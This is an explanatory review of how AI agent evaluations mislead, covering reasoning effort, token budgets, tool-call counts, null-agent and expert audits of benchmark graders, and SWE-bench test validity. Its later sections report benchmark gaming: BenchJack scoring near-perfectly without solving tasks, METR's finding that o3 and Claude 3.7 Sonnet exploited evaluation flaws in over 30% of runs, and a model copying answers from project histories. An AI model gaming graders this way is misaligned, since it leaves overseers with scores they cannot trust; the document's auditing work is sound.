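Kapoor and colleagues compared low or no reasoning effort with high effort in 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. In 21 of them, high effort gave equal or lower accuracy. They say in their abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 about 40% of the time. The comparison is better evidence that effort made no consistent difference than that it reduced accuracy. For the Claude models, "high"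 also meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

Later studies found more benefit. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. Models that wrote more did not score better than models that wrote less.

Kimi had the most trouble with tasks that test whether an agent notices an unclaimed problem in a shared workspace. On 28 of these tasks, high effort raised its token output by 26%, but its tool calls fell from 89 to 54 per run and its pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. It concentrated on the task it had been given and read less of the workspace. Of the two activity measures, only tool calls moved in the same direction as the pass rate in this comparison.

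Token counts can also rise with little change in the number of steps. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort added turns to runs on SWE-bench Verified. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the number of turns hardly changed, and the extra tokens went into reasoning between turns.

Lower effort settings do not reliably save tokens. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at the lowest effort setting and all of them at the highest, with almost no change in token use. Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, more than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652).

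An overall gain can hide losses on particular tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that runs at higher effort often solved more tasks in total but failed some that runs at lower effort had solved. Random variation between runs could produce such reversals even if higher effort never lowered the chance of success on any task. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), agents built statistical models, and higher effort reliably increased token use and the length of the code they submitted. More expensive runs by the same agent were not consistently better, except for Claude Code in one condition, where cost and performance had a rank correlation of 0.71.

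### Unnecessary tool calls

The number of tool calls is a poor guide to thoroughness when agents call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models made an average of 0.93 calls on simple questions and only 0.05 to 0.15 more on complex ones. Gemini 3's score was 11.49% lower with tools than without.

In *OverAct* (2026), annotators reviewed 100 runs in which an agent had made more tool calls than the request needed, and judged each extra call as if they had made the request themselves. They did not want 71.2% of the extra calls, were neutral about 17.0% and approved of 11.8%. In this sample, a higher call count usually meant more actions that the user would have refused.

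A low tool-call count is not a sign of quality. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested prompts that discourage tool use. The prompts reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike, but each avoided call reduced accuracy much more on the hard tasks, where the agent needed the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made calls it did not need and omitted calls it did need. These two errors partly cancel in the total number of calls, so the total cannot reveal them.

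A tool can do harm even when the agent doesn't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models 500 questions, each with and without a related but unnecessary tool. The models' answer rate fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

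Writing a test looks like good engineering practice, so it is a more plausible sign of quality than a raw count of tool calls. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026; not the team that proposed the deep-thinking ratio) examined how often six models created new test files on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Tasks on which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
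|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The two columns correlate at −0.56 across the six models, but with so few models a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Within most of the models, the relation is positive. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote tests on 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it failed. The relation is negative again when measured by how often agents ran their test files. They ran them an average of 6.45 times on unsolved tasks and 4.82 times on solved ones. An agent whose repair keeps failing has more reason to run its tests again.

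Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to see whether writing tests affects success. When asked to write at least one test file, GPT-5.2 began doing so on 93.2% of tasks. It solved 359 tasks both before and after the change, but used 19.8% more output tokens with the new prompt. Twenty-seven tasks went from failure to success, and 27 went from success to failure. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks.

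None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. For Kimi, the plausible range runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the experiment does not show that its tests were useless. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or check their work in other ways. Each task had only one run per prompt, and some of the original runs used slightly different software. The effects may be small partly because most of the tests printed values for the agent to inspect more often than they checked a result automatically.

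Kapoor and colleagues' log analysis seems to contradict this. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks and found that agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Verification included cross-checking search results as well as writing tests. The association may arise partly because an agent that never reaches a plausible answer has nothing to verify.

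### Experiments that raise the token budget

Agents' success rates have risen substantially in experiments that gave them larger token budgets. For its study *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security company Irregular and let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

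*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. According to AISI's summary, *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

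The curves in these experiments cannot fall, because a task counts as solved from the first success onwards. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions, the agent also saw whether each answer was correct and could submit up to 999 answers, with the run ending at the first correct one. A user without an answer key might not get the same gain. The size of the increase and the point where it stops are still informative.

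Small token budgets reduce agents' success most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

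Extra budget can also be mistaken for better design. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared web-browsing agents that had memory and skill modules with a plain agent that spent a similar budget on more browsing. On the WebArena benchmark, the plain agent had the highest average success rate with each of the three models tested.

These results concern the number of tokens an agent is allowed to use, not the number it actually uses, so they don't show that token count is a good measure of capability. Agents with the same token budget can also perform very differently. In AISI's tests on a simulated 32-step attack, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps within 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

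### What logs cannot settle

An agent can stop once it succeeds, but a failing run often continues until something, such as a round limit, ends it. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding the repair in each round, and stops when it finds it or after 20 rounds. Its successful runs last 7.2 rounds on average and its failed runs last 20, so length is negatively correlated with success even though each extra round gives the agent another chance to find the repair.

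Agents that give up early have the opposite effect on the correlation. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to process large workloads efficiently, and 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent concluded that its workload of millions of items held only 49, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. Short failures like this raise the correlation between run length and success, while long failures lower it, so the result for a set of logs depends on the mix of the two. This may be one reason why Bai and colleagues found a small rise followed by a plateau.

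Limits on steps or time also distort the record, because the log of an interrupted run doesn't show how long the task needed. GLM-5.2 wrote a passing Python solution to all 100 of Wu and colleagues' problems at some point, but 26 of those runs hit the ten-minute limit before the agent submitted. However, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one set of hacking tests, even though it lowers success rates. Without the cap, the models succeed too often for the tests to measure how long a task they can handle.

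Token counts are not always comparable. Bai and colleagues add input and output tokens, while Wu and colleagues count only output. Models from different companies also divide the same text into tokens differently. Anthropic includes reasoning in its output count without reporting it separately, so Trivedi and Schmitt counted characters of reasoning instead.

Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost, because the price depends on the kind of token. When Bai and colleagues ran their tests, a million tokens on GPT-5 cost $1.25 for new input, $0.125 for repeated input (input the system had recently processed) and $10 for output. A run of 2 million tokens would cost $0.80 if 95% were repeated input, 2.5% new input and 2.5% output. It would cost $2.25 if 50% were repeated input, 45% new input and 5% output. Comparing repeated runs of one model on one task avoids the differences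 between companies, but the evaluator still has to decide which kind of token to count.

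## Audits of agent benchmarks with do-nothing agents and log review

Agent studies take their success rates from benchmark graders, so a correlation between tool calls and success means little if the grader is often wrong. Researchers audit graders mainly by running an agent that cannot have done the work and checking its score, or by having experts read the logs of real runs and compare their own judgments with the grader's results.

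### The two conditions of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark designers on two conditions. *Outcome validity* means the grader correctly reports whether the agent succeeded at the task. *Task validity* means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. A score is evidence of capability only when both conditions hold.

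A task can be too easy because the agent can open a file that contains the answer, or impossible because it depends on a website that has since changed. A grader can pass incorrect work, or reject correct work that doesn't match the expected answer word for word.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven. These flaws inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, and by about 31 points on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

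They also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. For one type of attack, the grader gave credit if a particular command appeared in the database log, even if the database had never executed it. Because the grader counted attempts as successes, it overstated success by 32.5 points.

### A null agent on τ-bench

A *null agent* does nothing, or gives the same output every time. Its score shows how well an agent can do on a benchmark without any ability. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, a null agent won most of its comparisons with a constant text, but its designers had to craft that text carefully. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, an agent can score points by returning empty responses.

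In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent has company rules to follow and tools that read or change a database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in, and on some tasks also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts.

In some tasks, the customer requests something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, so the correct final database is identical to the initial one. A null agent, which never replies, also leaves the database unchanged and therefore passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. The null agent's 38% on the airline set was higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

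The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the gap between 35% and 38% is less than two tasks and could be chance. A working agent can still score below a do-nothing agent, because it can fail a refusal task by giving in to the customer. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists two agents below 38%, at 35.6% and 32.0%. The best agents there scored just under 59%.

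Zhu and colleagues' paper describes the null agent's success as a failure of task validity, but their website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Which kind of failure it is depends on what counts as doing the task. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, the null agent does it, and the task is too easy. If the task is to give the customer a correct refusal, the task is valid but the grader doesn't check for the refusal.

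### Reading a score against the null

The usual adjustment expresses a score as a share of the room above the null. For an observed score s and a null score n,

adjusted score = (s − n) / (1 − n)

If a do-nothing agent scores 38% on a benchmark, an agent that scores 50% has an adjusted score of 12/62, or about 19%. On the retail set, where the do-nothing agent scores 6%, an agent that scores 50% has an adjusted score of about 47%.

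The adjustment assumes that the agent passes every task the null agent passes. Let p be the agent's pass rate on those tasks and q its pass rate on the others. Then s = np + (1 − n)q, and the adjusted score equals q when p is 1 and understates q when p is lower. The combinations below all give a total of 50%.

| Pass rate on tasks the null agent passes (p) | Pass rate on all other tasks (q) |
|---|---|
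| 100% | 19% |
| 75% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 65% |
| 0% | 81% |

The 19% is therefore the lowest possible pass rate on tasks that require a database change. The formula also gives no credit for refusing properly, although an airline would want an agent that can do this.

Subtracting a do-nothing agent's score from the scores of two agents on the same benchmark cannot change their order. Suppose 38% of the tasks call for refusal, and a do-nothing agent passes only those. Agent A passes 95% of the refusal tasks and 20% of the others, while agent B passes 40% and 50%. A scores 48.5% and B 46.2%. After subtracting the do-nothing score and rescaling so that a perfect score is still 100%, A leads 17% to 13%, although B is much better at requests that need action. A buyer can see this only if the evaluator reports the two groups of tasks separately. Even then, A's 95% could come from good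 judgment or from doing very little.

### Repairs to τ-bench

The airline tasks had other faults. In *SABER*, a study from Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the airline and retail answer keys and released a corrected version of the benchmark, τ-Bench Verified. The answer key for one retail task included exchanging an item for an identical one, although the rules allow exchanges only for a different version of the product.

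In an airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow this only after the agent changes or cancels the booking, and the customer wanted neither, so the correct response was to look up the customer's details and change nothing. A do-nothing agent fails this task under the old key and passes it under the corrected one, so fixing an answer key can raise its score.

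Princeton's leaderboard instead dropped the faulty tasks. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and gives reasons for excluding the rest, including wrong passenger details, answer keys that contradict the airline's rules, and requests about dates already past. The highest accuracy listed is 83.1%, against 58.8% on the full set. This suggests that the excluded tasks mostly made agents look worse than they were, though some may have been harder. The do-nothing agent's 38% on the full set can't be applied to the smaller set, because anywhere from none to all 19 of the tasks it passed could be among the remaining 26. Its score there could therefore be between 0% and 73%.

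Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, says the changes fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading, and that many of them came from Amazon's audits. Victor Barres, one of the maintainers, dates the release to 18 March 2026, and the maintainers now mark the original version as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Sierra's announcement gives no null score for the repaired tasks, so anyone using them should run a null agent first.

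### The always-rising predictor

Trivial baselines can test graders as well as agents. Robot developers use graders called *reward models*, which estimate from video how far a robot has progressed in its task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 of these models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Human annotators had marked when each robot made progress and when it lost progress, for instance by dropping an object.

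The researchers compared the graders with a predictor that ignores the video and always answers that progress is rising. This is right for 90.2% of the one-second steps in which progress changed, so plain accuracy would flatter it. They therefore used F1, which combines precision (the share of a grader's "falling" answers that are right) and recall (the share of real falls it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

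They calculated F1 separately for rising and falling steps and averaged the two. The always-rising predictor gets 0.948 for rising steps and 0 for falling ones, an average of 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised graders that worked from a single camera scored lower.

Graders did worst on videos in which a robot handled objects competently but broke the instructions by picking up the wrong object, putting the right one in the wrong place or skipping a required step. On these videos, 19 of 26 graders scored below the predictor that always reports rising progress. General-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 detected many dropped objects, but they were hardly more likely to report a fall in progress after an object was put in the wrong place than at any other time. A wrong placement involves the same reaching, gripping and releasing as a right one, and most graders evidently gave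 credit for the motion.

A grader can score below the always-rising predictor and still be useful. Most of the graders detect some setbacks, which the predictor never does, but lose points through false alarms. The median specialised grader reported a fall in 25% of the steps where progress was rising.

A common test of these graders would not have revealed the problem. It measures how well a grader's progress estimates correlate with elapsed time in successful runs, assuming that progress should increase as the robot works. Liang and colleagues tested a control that used only elapsed time, and it scored a perfect 1.000, higher than every real grader.

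Many of the graders were better at judging whole runs. In 28 tasks with runs of differing quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. A developer could reasonably use it to pick good runs, but should be wary of training a robot on its second-by-second estimates.

### False passes and false failures

A null agent can expose only *false passes*, where the grader accepts unsuccessful work. To find *false failures*, where the grader rejects successful work, Zhu and colleagues recommend running a solver known to be correct, which should pass every task. Experts can find both kinds of error by reading logs.

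*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) reports a review in which three experts read the logs of 496 tasks from four benchmarks that test how well agents use tools. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | What the grader examines | Tasks reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
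|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Claims in the answer, judged by a model | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Tool calls and the state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | The log and answer, judged by a model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Only one agent took each benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the others. The rates could differ for agents that make different mistakes.

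On τ²-Bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, the grader gave the wrong verdict on 11 of 112 tasks (9.8%). Eight were false failures and three were false passes. Because these errors partly cancel, the agent's score was too low by only five tasks, or 4.5 points. A benchmark score can therefore be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, which matters to anyone who uses those verdicts to study what successful runs have in common.

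One false pass resembles the null agent's passes. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without using the return tool. The agent passed because the grader did not require a return and the database had not changed.

In one of the false failures, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all five expected tool calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. The grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this as a retail task although it concerns air travel, so their records may also contain some errors.

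Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which first checks the resulting state with ordinary software and uses a model only to judge qualities such as clear communication. Across 420 runs by six models, its verdicts matched the experts' 95.5% of the time. All 19 errors were false failures, and errors in one direction can also distort comparisons. The agreement rate can't be compared fairly with those of the other four benchmarks because the tasks and most of the models were different.

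The 19 errors were unevenly spread across the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 of the 70 tasks according to both the benchmark and the experts. The grader was too strict with GPT-4o-mini, which passed 58 tasks according to the benchmark and 64 according to the experts, and with MiniMax-M3, which passed 62 and 66. As a result, Sonnet appeared to lead GPT-4o-mini by eight tasks instead of two, and MiniMax-M3 by four when they were tied.

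### Graders that expect one sequence of calls

Some false failures occur because a grader compares the agent's calls with a reference list, a practice Anthropic found brittle. Suppose the reference solution finds a customer by email address, opens the order and issues a refund. A strict comparison would fail an agent that searches by name and postcode and issues the same refund. Vaghasiya and colleagues call this *trajectory lock-in*.

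A grader that checks the result can still be too strict. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4), the grader compares the state of a simulated system with the expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-step tasks from this benchmark. The agent failed 25 of them, 20 because the states did not match. Some of these 20 were real failures, in which the agent had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the request, or the grader had stopped the run before the agent could correct a mistake.

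Cuadron and colleagues' work suggests that departures from a successful reference run are more likely to matter when they involve calls that change the database, such as cancelling a booking, than calls that only read it. For three models on τ-bench, they measured how far the number of each kind of call differed from the number in the reference run. Each extra or missing call that changed the database was associated with a 55% to 96% reduction in the odds of success. For read-only calls, the reduction was 1% to 19%, and it was not statistically significant in half of the six comparisons.

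Part of this contrast comes from the grading method, since the grader checks the database and reading doesn't change it. But the contrast is another reason to distrust a total count of tool calls, because an agent can make ten unnecessary lookups without harming the customer, while one unnecessary cancellation can make it fail the task.

### Scores that change when the test is repeated

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, averaging 69.4% with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If two systems vary this much and each is run once, their scores must differ by about 15 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

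Each repetition reran both the agent and the grader, so the spread reflects variation in both. The grader varies because one model call writes a list of criteria for the task and another judges the run against them. The same run could be graded against a strict list one time and a lenient one the next.

The standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs suggests that something raised or lowered the results of many tasks together within a run. If the 95 tasks varied independently, an average of 69.4% would give a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points, and only if every task were equally likely to be passed. In practice it would be smaller, because some tasks are nearly always passed and others nearly always failed. With 23 runs, however, the 5.4 figure is uncertain by about 0.8 points. The researchers did not grade the same saved logs repeatedly, which would have separated the grader's share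 of the variation from the agent's.

### Automated auditors

Expert review is slow, at 11 minutes per task, and several groups now use AI agents to audit benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which has Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instructions, environment and grading code. ABA marks a problem as major if the problem makes the task unsolvable as written. It found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%).

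Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings from ABA, and at least partly confirmed 91%. If that 73% held for all major findings, the share of tasks with a major problem would be closer to 19%. But ABA also misses problems. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, fixed independently.

ABA can also read the logs of earlier runs, which reveals problems that appear only when an agent tries the task. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the flagged tasks raised models' average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings.

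Repairs to Terminal-Bench are more direct evidence of false failures than score gains from removing tasks, because removing hard tasks would also raise scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1, and several that no agent had solved became solvable. Scores rose most on tasks where outdated software, insufficient resources or wrong instructions had caused the failures.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for ways to get a high score without doing the work. It is built around eight recurring flaws, such as failing to keep the agent separate from the grader. A coding agent inspects a benchmark and then tries to score as highly as possible through the official procedure, using only what a model under test could see and do. It reached a near-perfect score on nine of ten popular benchmarks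 without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%.

Repairs worked only on soundly designed benchmarks. After one round of fixes, BenchJack's original method almost always stopped working, but BenchJack often found another. On four benchmarks with better separation between agent and grader, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that fixing the code was not enough for benchmarks where the agent and grader shared an environment, and that these needed a redesign.

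### Exploitable flaws and published scores

BenchJack's result shows what an agent could score if it set out to avoid the work. The scores on those nine leaderboards may not have been obtained that way, since an agent that tries to do the tasks may never come across the flaw.

OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, shows that a benchmark can be exploitable even when some of its published scores are too low. BenchJack could get a near-perfect score on it without solving any tasks. But Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which they estimate lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 points.

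A null agent scores 38% on τ-bench, but a real agent that passes the same tasks may have earned those points by looking up each booking, finding the rule and explaining the refusal.

There is evidence that flaws raised a few published scores. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records of later changes. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew a set of τ-bench results from its leaderboard because, according to *TAU-bench Airline*, the worked examples given to the agent included tasks from the test.

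Models also sometimes find such flaws without being told to look. Wang, Li and colleagues cite METR's finding that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Checking whether a particular score depends on a flaw therefore means reading that system's logs. At the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts, reading 100 randomly chosen passing runs would take about 18 hours. If 3% of the passes came from a flaw, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one such pass.

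## Passing tests compared with expert judgment of the code

Most coding benchmarks grade an agent's work by running tests on it. The maintainers of a software project also read the code before deciding whether to accept it, so their decisions can serve as a reference for checking the test results. The most careful comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions used SWE-bench Verified.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

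Each SWE-bench task comes from a fault that developers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the original report and the code from before the fix, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. To grade the patch, the benchmark runs the tests that came with the developers' fix, plus others that check whether the rest of the program still works. The patch must pass every test. The agent does not see the tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

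The human developers wrote their tests to check one repair, so they can pass a wrong repair or fail a correct one. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks to remove bad ones, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### The METR maintainer study

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to their own projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. 265 of the patches had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

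The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR attributes this partly to the final decision being subjective, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

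The adjustment is based on 47 patches, and METR's standard errors leave out the uncertainty this creates. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the published standard errors indicate.

Some rejected patches failed to fix the reported fault or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something elsewhere in the project. The mildest rejections were for code quality problems, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. METR also tried a lower standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptance. The adjusted scores were still about half the test scores, so rejections of nearly acceptable patches do not explain the gap.

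Test scores also did not reflect some differences between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed on code quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, and its improvement over Opus 4 was mostly in code quality.

METR also asked whether the gap is growing. In its main analysis, test scores rose faster than acceptance, but this result depends heavily on which data are included.

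| Data used | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The average gap is similar in every adjusted row, but the growth estimate is positive for some projects and negative for others. METR calls the evidence on growth suggestive at best.

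METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models might do better.

The review also differed from ordinary practice. Maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, but knew the patches had passed tests. They ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches, and may have recognised some of the human ones. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large pieces of work.

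### Tests that reject correct work

METR's comparison was designed mainly to find false passes, while OpenAI looked for false failures in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and about 16% of the whole benchmark.

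In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. A test for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task does not mention this name, so a patch that fixes the fault but names the function differently fails before the test checks its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task had not requested. One task describes a single fault in a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two other faults that the human developer fixed at the same time.

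METR found far fewer false failures. Maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a patch on only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's sample was also different because it chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which a flawed test can cause. Its 59.4% is the share of difficult tasks with serious flaws. The share of failed patches that were correct is probably much lower, since a patch can fail a flawed test and also be wrong for other reasons.

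Flawed tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. One task in the audit requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written patch or exact wording from the description for some tasks, so at least part of the benchmark was in the models' training data.

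OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. By July 2026 it had withdrawn that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken.

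Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, so a valid patch could fail. In other tasks the tests covered too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers counted low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

Over eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% came from passing broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from tests that covered too little, and others may have come from recalled or copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A separate audit described in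 *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken".

### Many tests passed, few assignments completed

Agents can pass many tests but complete few assignments, even when every test is correct. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. It receives a short handover note and must learn the rest by questioning colleagues and reading company records, some of which conflict. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

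Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. If an agent meets each of n requirements with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ. For six requirements at 63% each, this is 0.63⁶, or about 6%.

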